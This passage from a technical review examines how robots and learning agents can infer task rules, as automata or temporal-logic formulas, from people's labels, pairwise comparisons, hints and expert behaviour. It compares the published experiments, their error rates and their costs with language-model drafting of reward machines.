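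Comparisons alone can't identify the DFA. As Shah and colleagues point out, a DFA that accepts every trace and one that rejects every trace are consistent with any preferences, so the learner needs at least one trace labelled "accept" and one labelled "reject". If the learner knows the order of 15 traces from worst to best, it can find the boundary between rejected and accepted traces with four labels, by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. But sorting 15 traces without ties takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case, or almost four for each of the 11 labels saved.

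The answer "incomparable" is more useful to Rahmani and Fu because they want to learn the ranking itself. In their example, a supervisor can't rank a bee robot that pollinates only tulips against one that pollinates two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. That answer rules out any automaton that ranks the pair. They also prove that deciding whether some automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, the same difficulty that arises with rewards in JIRP.

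### When one comparison is certain to separate two candidates

Suppose candidate A accepts x and rejects y, while candidate B accepts y and rejects x. If the user finds x better, B is wrong; if y, A is wrong; and if the two are equal, both are wrong. Only the answer "incomparable" rules out neither candidate. The no-water and dryer-first machines disagree in this way on the traces [recharge] and [water, dryer, recharge].

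No pair of traces meets this condition if one candidate accepts every trace that the other accepts. The lava-and-recharge machine, for example, accepts every trace that the drying machine accepts. A comparison may still rule out one of two such candidates, but for every pair of traces, at least one answer other than "incomparable" rules out neither.

### Fitting a DFA to both kinds of answer

As in L\*LM, a SAT solver looks for the smallest DFAs that fit the answers. The variable x(w, j) is true if trace w ends in state j, and z(j) is true if state j is accepting. A label determines whether the state where its trace ends is accepting. If the user prefers v to w, the formula includes the constraint

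(x(w, j) ∧ x(v, i)) → (z(j) → z(i))

for every pair of states i and j. If the DFA accepts w, it must therefore accept v as well.

The learner also relies on equivalence queries, which people answer poorly. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 people judge whether specifications in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, their answers were correct 45% of the time.

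### Choosing the next question

The user, or a designer, sets a cost a for each label and b for each comparison. The total cost is then

a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons).

Planning the least demanding sequence of questions in advance is infeasible, so the learner chooses one question at a time. It picks two candidate DFAs and up to four traces on which they differ. From these, it selects the label query and the comparison that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option works best, then chooses between the two questions.

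The bandit algorithm scores a question of cost c by its loss,

(c / max(a, b)) × (candidates left / candidates before),

where a lower loss is better. Two advisers recommend probabilities for the two questions. The pessimistic adviser uses the loss under the least helpful answer. It ignores "incomparable", since that answer never rules anything out and would make every comparison look useless. The historical adviser uses the average loss that each type of question has produced so far. If a user keeps answering "incomparable", this adviser is meant to shift towards labels. The algorithm draws one adviser at random, favouring the one with the better record, and then draws a question from that adviser's probabilities.

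When labels cost much more than comparisons, the loss can favour comparisons that remove few candidates. At a = 4 and b = 1, a label that halves the number of candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that removes only 10% has a loss of 0.225. The learner therefore leans towards the comparison, although halving the candidates this way would take seven comparisons, at a total cost of 7 instead of 4. Even a comparison that removes nothing has a lower loss than the label, at 0.25. Because the learner draws its choice at random, it can still pick a label in any round and doesn't get stuck, but it may waste many comparisons.

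### Contradictory answers

The learner can detect two kinds of user mistake. In one, the preferences don't form an order, such as when the user prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the other, the user prefers a trace labelled "reject" to one labelled "accept". For example, a user might reject [water, recharge] and accept [water, dryer, recharge], but then say that the first is better because it is quicker, and no DFA can fit all three answers.

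The SAT solver can then return a set of answers that contradict one another. The learner can show them to the user for correction or drop them. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the learner dropped them, which can discard correct answers along with the wrong one. As the error rate rose, the learner needed more questions to find the DFA.

Many mistaken answers don't contradict any other answer. If the user carelessly accepts [water, recharge] and no other answer conflicts with it, the learner may settle on the lava-and-recharge machine. A final round of redundant questions on sampled traces can catch some of these errors. But the program can't distinguish a slip from a sincere preference that doesn't respect membership. A user in a hurry might prefer a robot that recharges while wet to one that takes an hour to dry off, but still consider the wet recharge unacceptable.

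### Two experiments with simulated users

In every experiment, programs with access to the correct answer simulated the user. In the main one, the robot started with the rules about lava and recharging and had to learn the drying rule. The simulated user's preferences were random except that they respected membership, and it answered "incomparable" to about a tenth of the comparisons. A comparison always cost 1, and a label cost 1, 2, 4 or 8.

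As the cost of a label rose, the learner used fewer labels and more comparisons. With each doubling, it added an average of 2.03 comparisons for each label it removed. A version of L\* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task, not counting questions that the known rules could answer. With a label cost of 4, the new learner used fewer labels than L\* and the same number of equivalence queries, but it asked more questions in total.

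The other experiment used monotone predicates, which are rules with adjustable thresholds where moving a threshold in one direction can make more behaviour acceptable but never less. In the example, a car has to learn the longest journey and the smallest distance to other cars that its passenger will tolerate. Comparisons suit this problem well. Suppose one candidate allows up to 20 minutes and a distance of at least 2 metres, and another allows up to 30 minutes and at least 3 metres. A 15-minute trip that passes 2.5 metres from a parked car is acceptable only to the first candidate, and a 25-minute trip at 4 metres only to the second. If the passenger prefers one of these trips to the other, the candidate that rejects the preferred trip is wrong.

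Across 100 randomly generated rules, each doubling of the label cost added 2.4 comparisons for every label removed. When the label cost was low, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this to their greedy choice of questions and to settings tuned for high label costs.

In this experiment, membership didn't determine the order of some pairs. About a third of those pairs had a strict preference, so the simulated user must have rated many of the others as equal. "Equal" is the most informative answer, but real users may give it less often, because two successful trajectories usually differ in speed or smoothness.

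The results for the Tomita grammars can be used to check whether the trade is worthwhile. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also used this benchmark. This table uses the average counts over 20 trials with a label cost of 8. It omits equivalence queries, which were equally frequent with and without comparisons.

| Grammar | Labels, if used alone | Labels and comparisons, if combined | Cost of labels alone | Cost of the combination |
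|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 and 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 and 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 and 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 and 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 and 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 and 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 and 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

The combination was cheaper for five of the seven grammars at a label cost of 8, four at a cost of 4, two at 2, and none at 1. It was more expensive for grammars 4 and 7 at every label cost tested, perhaps because the loss formula favours unproductive comparisons. Larger versions of grammar 4 also required much more feedback. As the DFA grew from three states to six, with a label cost of 8, the average number of comparisons rose from 34 to 219 and the number of labels from 5 to 24.

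It is unclear whether a label would ever take a person eight times as much effort as a comparison. A person has to watch two trajectories to compare them, but only one to label it. If most of the effort is watching, a comparison takes about twice as much effort as a label, and the combination already took more effort for all seven grammars when comparisons and labels took the same effort. The case for comparisons then depends on their being more accurate.

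### Do people compare more accurately than they label?

Replacing each label with about two comparisons reduces the total number of mistakes only if people make mistakes less than half as often on comparisons as on labels. Shah and colleagues claim that people mislabel comparisons less often and cite three earlier studies, but none of them tested comparisons against accept-or-reject labels.

They credit one of these studies with the insight that comparisons are more accurate but less informative than membership queries. The original sentence, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), contrasts comparisons with demonstrations instead. The paper's reasons are that robots with many joints are hard to steer and that people may not want a robot to behave as they do. Neither is a problem for someone who only accepts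 or rejects what a robot has done.

The other two studies compared relative judgements with rating scales:

- Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Likert ratings*, had 73 children and 72 adults judge how trustworthy faces looked. Some used a five-point scale, and others picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces. Individuals who picked faces were more consistent from one session to the next. But when the researchers averaged the adults' judgements, the ratings were slightly more reliable, at 0.98 against 0.95.
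- In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, a 2015 study by Phelps, Naeger and colleagues, readers judged the sharpness of ten copies of a chest X-ray, blurred to different degrees. Agreement with the true sharpness was 1.0 for pairwise comparisons and 0.83 for a ten-point scale. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers used only the ranking implied by the scale scores.

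The X-ray result suggests the readers could see the differences and had trouble only assigning numbers to them. An accept-or-reject label doesn't require a ten-point scale, but the user still has to apply the same standard from one trace to the next. That may be easy when the rule is clear, such as "never touch lava", and hard when the rule depends on a matter of degree, such as how close a car may pass.

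Later studies of still images and survey items found similar but inconclusive results. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (2024), five radiologists and a resident judged abdominal scans. On the set with larger differences in quality, their agreement was 0.67 with a five-point scale and 0.79 with pairwise comparisons, but the confidence intervals overlap. The form of a relative question also affects reliability. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, found that people repeated their answers more reliably when they picked the best and worst items than when they ranked a whole set.

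Evidence on tasks that unfold over time is scarcer. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), 27 people each taught a robot to set a table in a permitted order. Each person gave two demonstrations and then accepted or rejected three attempts, which the robot chose because it was least certain how the person would judge them. After each person's teaching, the robot set the table correctly in every test. The most probable formula learned from this teaching was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the stricter task and for two of the six who taught a task with optional items. People can evidently give useful labels for such tasks. However, the study included no comparisons, and the researchers told people what to teach, so nobody had to work out their own standard.

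Two more recent studies each used one type of question. In the first part of *FARPLS* (2024), participants compared 36 pairs of trajectories in which a robot picked up and placed objects, and explained their choices while watching a recording of the session. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated single trajectories of a simulated robot arm. They often gave different ratings to trajectories that earned similar rewards, and some used more of the rating categories than others. This could mean that the ratings were unreliable, or that people cared about something the reward function didn't measure.

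None of these studies asked the same people to both compare and label the same trajectories. The newest system for learning temporal-logic formulas from questions, described in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), uses labels without comparisons, on the assumption that people who can't write a formula can still judge whether a trace is acceptable. A program supplied the labels in its experiments, and the paper leaves tests with human users and mistaken labels to future work.

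## Asking about traces on which candidate formulas disagree

In November 2026, Roy and Huang published a method that avoids the equivalence queries that Shah and colleagues' learner needs. Roy and Huang's learner lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size, and the user only labels traces as acceptable or unacceptable. The learner chooses traces on which two of the remaining formulas disagree, so each label rules out at least one formula. L\*LM's candidate elimination is similar, but the candidates are small DFAs and a language model answers the questions.

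### LtlTalk: one demonstration and five candidates

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar had already built LtlTalk, a system that chooses questions this way (*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, 2020). The user types a command for a simulated robot and then demonstrates it once by steering the robot over a grid of dry and wet tiles.

Many formulas fit a single demonstration, including one that accepts everything. LtlTalk therefore derives examples of failure from two assumptions. It assumes the user would have stopped earlier if a shorter demonstration had been enough, so it counts every incomplete beginning of the demonstration as a failure. It also assumes the user picked up no more items than necessary, so it counts picking up fewer as a failure. A solver then looks for five formulas that fit these examples, preferring short ones that match the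 words of the command.

For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", the candidates included taking one red item, taking one item of any colour, taking every red item, and crossing a wet tile before taking every red item. LtlTalk showed the user a new map in which the robot took a green triangle from that location, and the user rejected it. On the next map, the robot stayed dry and took one of two red items. The user accepted this, leaving only the first candidate, taking one red item.

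Because LtlTalk can change the map, its questions can cover situations that the original map doesn't contain. If a user demonstrated recharging on a grid without water, LtlTalk could still show a wet robot at a charger, provided the candidate formulas disagreed about it.

In tests on ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs. It needed an average of 2.4 questions, and the user would have waited 9.6 seconds in total. The paper reports no study with human participants, so these figures don't show how well people would answer. The solver's first choice was right in only 15 runs, so the questions helped. The words of the command also helped, since LtlTalk found the formula in only nine runs when the solver ignored them.

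The intended formula was among the five candidates in 38 runs, the same number that succeeded, so the failures came from the list of candidates and not from the questions. Ten of the 12 failures were on two tasks whose formulas were larger than the size limit. One of these tasks still failed when the researchers raised the limit. Its command was to get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1), in either order, but LtlTalk learned a formula that required the order used in the demonstration. With a second demonstration, it found the right formula.

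### Keeping every formula up to a size limit

Roy and Huang replace the five candidates with a complete list. They measure a formula's size by counting its operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counting as one. For example, G(pickup → F deliver) has size 5. They also limit how deeply temporal operators can be nested, usually to two levels.

The learner works as follows:

1. The user labels a few initial traces.
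2. The learner builds formulas from smaller ones and keeps those that fit the labels. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without a question.
4. Otherwise, the user labels the trace. If the label contradicts the hypothesis, the rival takes its place. The learner also removes every other formula that doesn't fit the new label.
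5. When no rivals remain, the learner adds larger formulas and repeats the process until it reaches the size limit.

To find a trace for step 3, the learner first tries all short traces. If the two formulas agree on all of them, it uses progression, rewriting both formulas after each possible event until one would accept the trace so far and the other would reject it. This gives the shortest trace on which they disagree.

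Short traces are easier for a person to judge, but the environment may not allow them. A learner that has a model of the environment can restrict its search to possible traces.

### Learning "deliver before the next pickup"

Suppose a user wants a robot to follow each pickup with a later delivery before it picks up anything else. The formula is

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

The user first accepts a trace in which a pickup is followed by a delivery, and rejects a single-step trace in which both happen at once. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This becomes the hint G(pickup → F deliver), which is true of every acceptable trace but neither requires nor forbids a second pickup.

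Later in the run, the learner's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some later step but allows other pickups in between. Its rival is the correct formula. The learner asks about [pickup, pickup, deliver], which the hypothesis accepts and the rival rejects. The user rejects the trace, so the correct formula becomes the new hypothesis.

The learner still has to rule out the other formulas that fit the labels. It finishes after 16 labels, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

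### Hints that rank and hints that restrict

The learner can request a hint at two levels. At the first level, the user only identifies the type of problem. At the second, the user names the events involved, and a person or a program has to translate the answer into a formula. Roy and Huang suggest using a language model for this step but don't test one.

| First level: type of problem | Second level: details | Examples of matching formulas |
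|---|---|---|
| Something forbidden happens | Which event, and when? | G ¬a |
| Something required is missing | Which event, and when should it happen? | F a, G(b → F a) |
| Events happen in the wrong order | Which events, and what is the right order? | a U b, F(a ∧ F b) |
| A task is unfinished | Which task, and what would finish it? | F a, F G a |
| Something happens too often or too rarely | Which event, and what should change? | G F a |

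The learner can use a first-level hint to rank the rival formulas, so that it tries those closest to the hinted type first. A wrong hint leads to a poor order but can't eliminate the right formula, because the learner removes a formula only when a label contradicts it or when it finds that the formula is equivalent to the hypothesis.

Alternatively, the learner can restrict its search to formulas that match the hint, and consider others only if none of these fits the labels. A wrong hint can then permanently exclude the right formula. Suppose the robot's user wants the drying rule but carelessly says that the robot must always visit a dryer before it recharges. As a second-level hint, this restricts the search to formulas that reject [recharge]. These formulas all agree on that trace, so the learner will never ask about it. Unless the user accepted such a trace at the start, the learner may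 settle on a formula that makes dry robots visit a dryer too.

The next table shows how often the learner found the right formula in Roy and Huang's experiments and how many labels it used on average, including the initial ones. "Free" traces can contain any sequence of events, while the others must be possible in a given environment.

| First-level hint | Found, free traces | Labels | Found, environments | Labels |
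|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct, used for ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct, used as a restriction | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong, used for ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong, used as a restriction | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |

Ranking was safe but saved almost no labels. Restriction saved 10% of labels on free traces and 16% in environments when the hint was correct, but often failed when it was wrong. The user would have no warning, because runs with wrong restrictions also finished sooner.

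Second-level hints saved about two labels per run on the targets that had such a hint. When the hints were wrong, the learner found the right formula in only 58 of 100 runs on free traces. Some of these failures were trivial. In one case, the learned formula differed from the right one only on the empty trace.

The savings are also optimistic because a program with full knowledge of the target chose the hints. At the second level, it picked the strongest suitable requirement. A person would have to think of the requirement and express it clearly, which could take more effort than labelling two short traces.

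### What the learner can guarantee

The learner is certain to find the right formula, or an equivalent one, if that formula is within the size limit and all labels and any hints used as restrictions are correct. The learner must also compare its hypothesis with every rival and find a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. After the initial sample, it needs at most N − 1 labels, where N is the number of formulas on the list that differ in meaning. This bound is of little practical use with millions of formulas, but a label usually eliminates many formulas at once.

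When the learner works in an environment, the guarantee covers only traces that can occur there. In a taxi task from the experiments, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then eventually deliver" are equivalent because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. The learner can return either formula, and the choice matters only if someone later uses the formula in a different environment.

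A second guarantee applies even if the learner stops before comparing every rival. Once it has fixed its final hypothesis, the user labels P new traces drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, either one of these labels contradicts the hypothesis or the hypothesis is wrong on at most a share

ln(1/δ)/P

of the traces from the same source. For δ = 0.05 and P = 60, this share is about 5%. Like REMAP's random checks, these tests can miss mistakes on rare traces.

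Roy and Huang measured this weakness. They let the learner stop early, which produced 44 wrong formulas on free traces and 135 in environments. Sixty random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas from free traces but only three of the 135 from environments, and 300 tests exposed only 21 of the 135. Random actions rarely complete a task in these environments, so most random traces never reach the point where the formulas differ. The undetected formulas were wrong on an estimated 0.2% of random traces or fewer.

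### The experiments

The experiments covered 36 target formulas, 20 on free traces and 16 in four environments: an office grid, a taxi task and two sizes of DoorKey. Across 5,540 runs with different settings, a program with access to the target formula supplied every label and hint. The learner started with ten labelled traces and was given the target's size to within one.

When it compared all rivals, the learner always found the target or an equivalent formula. On free traces, it needed an average of 6.2 labels after the first ten. The average total rose from 10.6 labels for formulas of size 2 to 20.9 for formulas of size 7, with a maximum of 32. For the largest formulas, the learner generated up to 5.1 million candidates and took about eight seconds per run.

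In environments, the reported average of 2.5 further labels is the average total of 12.5 minus the ten initial traces. Some of these runs used only five labels in total, so the initial traces probably included duplicates that counted once. The learner therefore probably chose more than 2.5 questions per run on average.

The learner could also stop early, once the first three rivals in its list produced no question. Its success then depended on the order in which it tried them:

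| Rivals tried first | Found, free traces | Found, environments |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Most similar to the hypothesis | 64 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Least similar to the hypothesis | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 |
| Those whose question splits the list most evenly | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 |

The most similar rivals were often the hypothesis written in another way. If all three were equivalent to it, the learner stopped while formulas with a different meaning were still on the list. Comparing every rival took at most 2.5 more labels on average on free traces and 3.8 in environments, depending on the order. There is little reason to stop early, since the user doesn't have to label any traces for equivalent rivals.

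In theory, splitting the candidate list evenly saves many questions. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, point out that LtlTalk may need n − 1 questions to choose among n candidates, while questions that halve the list each time need only about log₂ n. For a million candidates, that is about 20 questions instead of 999,999. But when Roy and Huang's learner compared all rivals, splitting the list evenly reduced the average only from 16.2 labels to 15.7 on free traces. The simpler order probably already eliminated large parts of the list with each label.

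Computing power limits this method more than the number of questions does. The robot's drying formula, (¬lava ∧ (water → (¬recharge U dryer))) U recharge, has size 9, while the largest targets in the experiments had size 7. One run with a size limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. It used three propositions, and with the robot's four the list would be several times longer. A SAT solver can avoid storing the list, but with the same size limit it finished only two of eight runs within ten minutes. It had already found the right formula in all eight and spent the remaining time ruling out different encodings of equivalent formulas.

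### How people answer such questions

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested distinguishing examples on people. Their tool, PICK, starts from a few candidates, which can come from a language model. It shows two examples at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one or answers "unsure".

In one study, 150 people with programming experience had to find the right regular expression for each of four descriptions, such as valid times in 24-hour format. A third of them read the candidate expressions and chose one directly, while the others classified examples, with or without the candidates in view.

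| Task | Chose directly | Classified examples, candidates shown | Classified examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The examples clearly helped on the first and third tasks, but the result for dates may overstate how well the method works. The correct outcome there was to eliminate every candidate, which can also happen when a participant answers inconsistently.

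Participants often gave inconsistent answers. In pilot studies, PICK dropped a candidate after one contrary answer, and many participants eliminated all the candidates. This happened noticeably less often when PICK required two contrary answers. Roy and Huang's learner removes a formula after one contrary label, so a single mistake by the user can permanently eliminate the right formula.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Eventually, Understanding*, that people new to temporal logic could use PICK to choose formulas about as accurately as people trained in it. These novices classified a median of eight traces to choose among three formulas, ten for seven and 13 for nine. A user who never made mistakes could choose among three formulas by classifying at most two traces. PICK needed more because it dropped a formula only after two answers that contradicted it and, in these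 studies, selected one only after the user had accepted at least four traces that fit it.

Requiring a second contrary answer is harder when two formulas are almost equivalent. The regular expressions a\* and a+ differ only on the empty string, so no second example can separate them. PICK lowers its threshold in such cases, so one careless answer can decide the result.

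## How drafted and inferred machines compare

Most of the systems so far rely on either a task description or answers about traces. The next table compares eight of them. "Program" means that a program with access to the correct answer took the user's place in the experiments.

| System | Input | Source of propositions | Who answers questions | Guarantee | Measure of correctness | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
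| LARL-RM | description, true rewards | given, or drafted in a variant | the environment, through its rewards | optimal policy in the limit, if labels are right | agents' learning curves | prompts, labelling function |
| *ARM-FM* | description, picture, simulator variables | drafted | critic model, sometimes a person | none about the user's intent | model as judge, agents' success | occasional comments |
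| RM-VLM | descriptions, recordings, physical constraints | drafted for all tasks together | vision-language model, about images | none about the user's intent | match with experts' machines | constraints, example images, some true labels |
| GraFT | sentence | given | nobody | grammatical formula | match with benchmark formulas | hundreds of training pairs |
| L\*LM | description, demonstrations, model of the robot's movement | given | language model | none about the user's intent | energy relative to the correct DFA | two demonstrations |
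| REMAP | possible events and rewards | given | program | smallest correct machine, if all answers are right | match with the hidden machine | comparisons and counterexamples |
| Shah and colleagues' learner | any rules already known | given | program | correct DFA, if the last equivalence answer is right | questions needed to find the hidden DFA | labels, comparisons and counterexamples |
| Roy and Huang's learner | size limit, a few labelled traces | given | program | right formula, if it is within the limit and all labels are right | equivalence to the hidden formula | about 16 labels |

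None of these experiments tests a drafting system and a learner that questions a user on the same tasks. Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared RM-VLM with imitation and with other ways of using a vision-language model. Roy and Huang compared their list of formulas with a SAT solver. *ARM-FM* includes a table that compares the system with L\*LM and LARL-RM, but the table lists what each method requires and contains no scores. ARM-FM and Roy and Huang's learner were both tested in the DoorKey environment, but ARM-FM's draft had to help an agent reach the goal, while Roy and Huang's learner had to identify formulas that the researchers had chosen in advance.

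### Why the published scores can't be subtracted

RM-VLM's drafts matched the experts' machines in 114 of 120 runs (95%), and Roy and Huang's learner found every target when it compared all rivals. These results don't show that asking questions is five percentage points better than drafting.

The drafting score measures whether a model and an expert interpret a sentence the same way, which they can do even if both misunderstand the user. The inference score measures whether an algorithm, with no sentence to interpret, can recover a hidden formula from the answers of a program that never makes a mistake.

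A fair comparison also requires knowing how often users mean something other than the expert's reading and how often they answer a question wrongly. Suppose the draft is always wrong for users who mean something else and right 95% of the time for the rest. Suppose also that the learner needs 16 labels and that labeling mistakes are independent. One wrong label eliminates the right formula, so the learner succeeds only if all 16 are correct.

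| Users who mean something else | Mistakes per label | Drafting succeeds | Asking for labels succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 44% |
| 20% | 5% | 76% | 44% |
| 20% | 1% | 76% | 85% |

The rates in the first two columns are invented, but plausible values can reverse the ranking. Neither published score contains any information about them.

### What each approach supplies

The clearest difference is that a drafting system works out the propositions from the task description, while both REMAP and Roy and Huang's learner are given them. Someone who gives a learner the list "lava, water, dryer, recharge" has already done part of the specification, because the list suggests that water and dryers matter. The number of questions the learner asks doesn't measure this work.

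ARM-FM and RM-VLM also supply the labelling function, while the learners that question a user take it as given. Their questions can't correct it either, because a user who judges the trace [water, recharge] isn't judging whether the robot was really on water.

The learners have stronger guarantees about the transitions. A correct answer about [water, recharge] can settle whether the drying rule applies, regardless of the description. A drafting system has no such guarantee, but it may get every transition right without any queries when the description is short and clear.

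Neither approach is good at setting reward values. A person had to rescale some of the values in ARM-FM, and REMAP depends on its teacher for exact values. The learners from Shah and colleagues and from Roy and Huang leave a designer to set the values.

### Learning a machine from how an expert acts

Some recent methods infer a reward machine without asking anyone to judge a trace. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the behaviour of an expert who performs the task optimally. The learner receives the map, the effects of each action and the proposition that holds in each cell, but no rewards. It also receives the probability that the expert takes each action in each cell, after every possible sequence of propositions up to some length.

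If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, the method infers that those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, when a robot is one step away from a charger, the expert steers it onto the charger if it is dry, but turns towards a dryer if it is wet. The machine therefore needs separate states for dry and wet. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories, and a second algorithm finds rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

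Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| × u²

are long enough, where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the robot's grid, with 64 cells and four states, that is 1,024 steps. Much shorter histories were enough in their examples. One task was to patrol four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid, where the formula gives 256 steps. With histories of six steps, the learner found six machines, which were all the same machine with its states renamed. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms, they used histories of nine steps, because the expert had to walk further to reach each stage of the task.

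A rule about something to avoid caused more trouble. In one example, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. After success it received a reward of 1 at every step, and after breaking the rule it received nothing more. In both cases its actions no longer affected its rewards, so it acted at random. More than 1,000 machines with four states fitted this behaviour, and so did a smaller one with three. A machine that fits may end in the same state after a success and a failure, so matching an expert's behaviour is a weaker standard than trace-equivalence.

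### Learning the propositions as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labels. The SAT solver must therefore assign every cell to a group, one per proposition, while finding the machine's transitions. The method still needs the map, the effects of actions and the expert's action probabilities, which it now needs after every sequence of cells.

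In a warehouse task on a 4-by-4 grid, a robot had to visit a pickup point and a drop-off point in turn while avoiding four dangerous cells. The learner recovered the correct machine from histories of up to nine steps. With no prior information about which cells mattered, it also put the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells into separate groups and all other cells into a fourth.

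The amount of data grows very quickly. On the patrol task, nine-step histories produced 414 million pairs that the machine had to separate, taking up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore added a way to choose informative histories. Their learner keeps a sample of the machines that still fit the data and looks for two histories that about half of them send to the same state and the other half send to different states. It then checks whether the expert acts differently after the two histories. The idea is the same as asking about a trace on which candidate machines disagree, but the expert shows what to do next instead of judging what has happened.

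The learner began with all 6,895 histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 possible solutions. It then checked up to 250 pairs at each greater length. It had found the right answer by length 13, after at most 1,750 pairs, in 29 of 30 runs with the larger of two sample sizes. With random pairs, an average of 378 solutions remained. Choosing the pairs also cut the total computing time roughly in half and reduced the memory needed for the pairs to 0.15 gigabytes.

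These numbers would be much larger for a human expert, because the learner needs exact probabilities. If a person turns left 50% of the time after one history and 60% after another, a researcher would have to observe each history about 390 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from recorded trajectories and describe their method as a foundation, not a complete practical system.

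The groups also have no names. A learner might find that seven cells of the grid affect whether the robot may recharge, but not that those cells contain water, so it couldn't recognise water on another map. A person can check what a drafted proposition such as "the robot is on water" means, and a vision-language model can look for water on other maps.

A third method, described by Dewidar and Umili (2025) in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learns from rewards. It trains a neural network to turn each observation into probabilities over a fixed number of symbols, and it represents the machine's transitions and rewards as tables of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the network and the tables together until they predict the rewards the agent received. The agent then uses the predicted machine state as its memory.

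Dewidar and Umili tested this on navigation tasks, with either the agent's coordinates or a 64-by-64 image as the observation. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which also carries information from one step to the next. The advantage was greatest when the agent had to avoid certain objects, which they attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one. So a rule that was ambiguous in an expert's behaviour can be easy to learn from rewards. However, they set the number of symbols to the true number, five, and mainly measured reward during training, which doesn't show whether the learned machine had the right structure.

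Like LARL-RM, this method needs an environment that already gives the right rewards. The two methods by Shehab and colleagues need an expert who already behaves as the user wants. A user who has only an idea of the task is unlikely to have either.

### Complete, incomplete and unusual descriptions

If a user can state every rule clearly, drafting a machine takes much less of their time than inferring one. A sentence about lava, water and dryers takes perhaps a minute to write, whereas a learner that relies on questions has to infer each rule from the user's answers. Even for formulas as short as "eventually recharge", Roy and Huang's learner used about 11 labels on average. A draft can still contain an error, such as GPT-4o's wrong transition on the Logic task, and the user may not notice it. A single careless answer can also make an inferred machine wrong.

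If the user forgets the drying rule and writes only "get to a charger without touching lava", a language model may leave the rule out or add it as common sense, and the finished machine doesn't show which parts came from the user. A learner whose propositions include water and dryers can query the user about [water, recharge]. But if a language model drafted those propositions from the same sentence, water may be missing, in which case the learner can't query the user about it and the inferred machine repeats the user's omission. Inference from behaviour avoids this problem, provided the data include what the expert does after getting wet.

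Other wishes go against common sense. Suppose a user wants the robot to drive through water before it recharges, to wash its wheels. A capable model would probably follow this rule if the user stated it. Otherwise, it would be unlikely to guess the rule and might even add the opposite one, that a wet robot must dry off first. A learner such as REMAP has no knowledge of water or batteries, so it has no reason to favor the drying rule over the washing rule. In Shah and colleagues' framework, a user who prefers [water, recharge] to [recharge] rules out the machine with the drying rule in one answer. That answer doesn't rule out the machine that ignores water, so the learner would also need to find out that [recharge] alone is unacceptable.

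### An experiment that would decide between them

A direct test would have to grade every machine against what a particular person wanted. The researchers must therefore know that person's intention without putting it into words that the person could copy. Participants could instead learn each task by steering the robot and seeing which attempts succeed, until they judge at least 18 of 20 new trajectories correctly. The researchers could also use the mistakes in these judgments to estimate how reliable each participant's later answers are likely to be.

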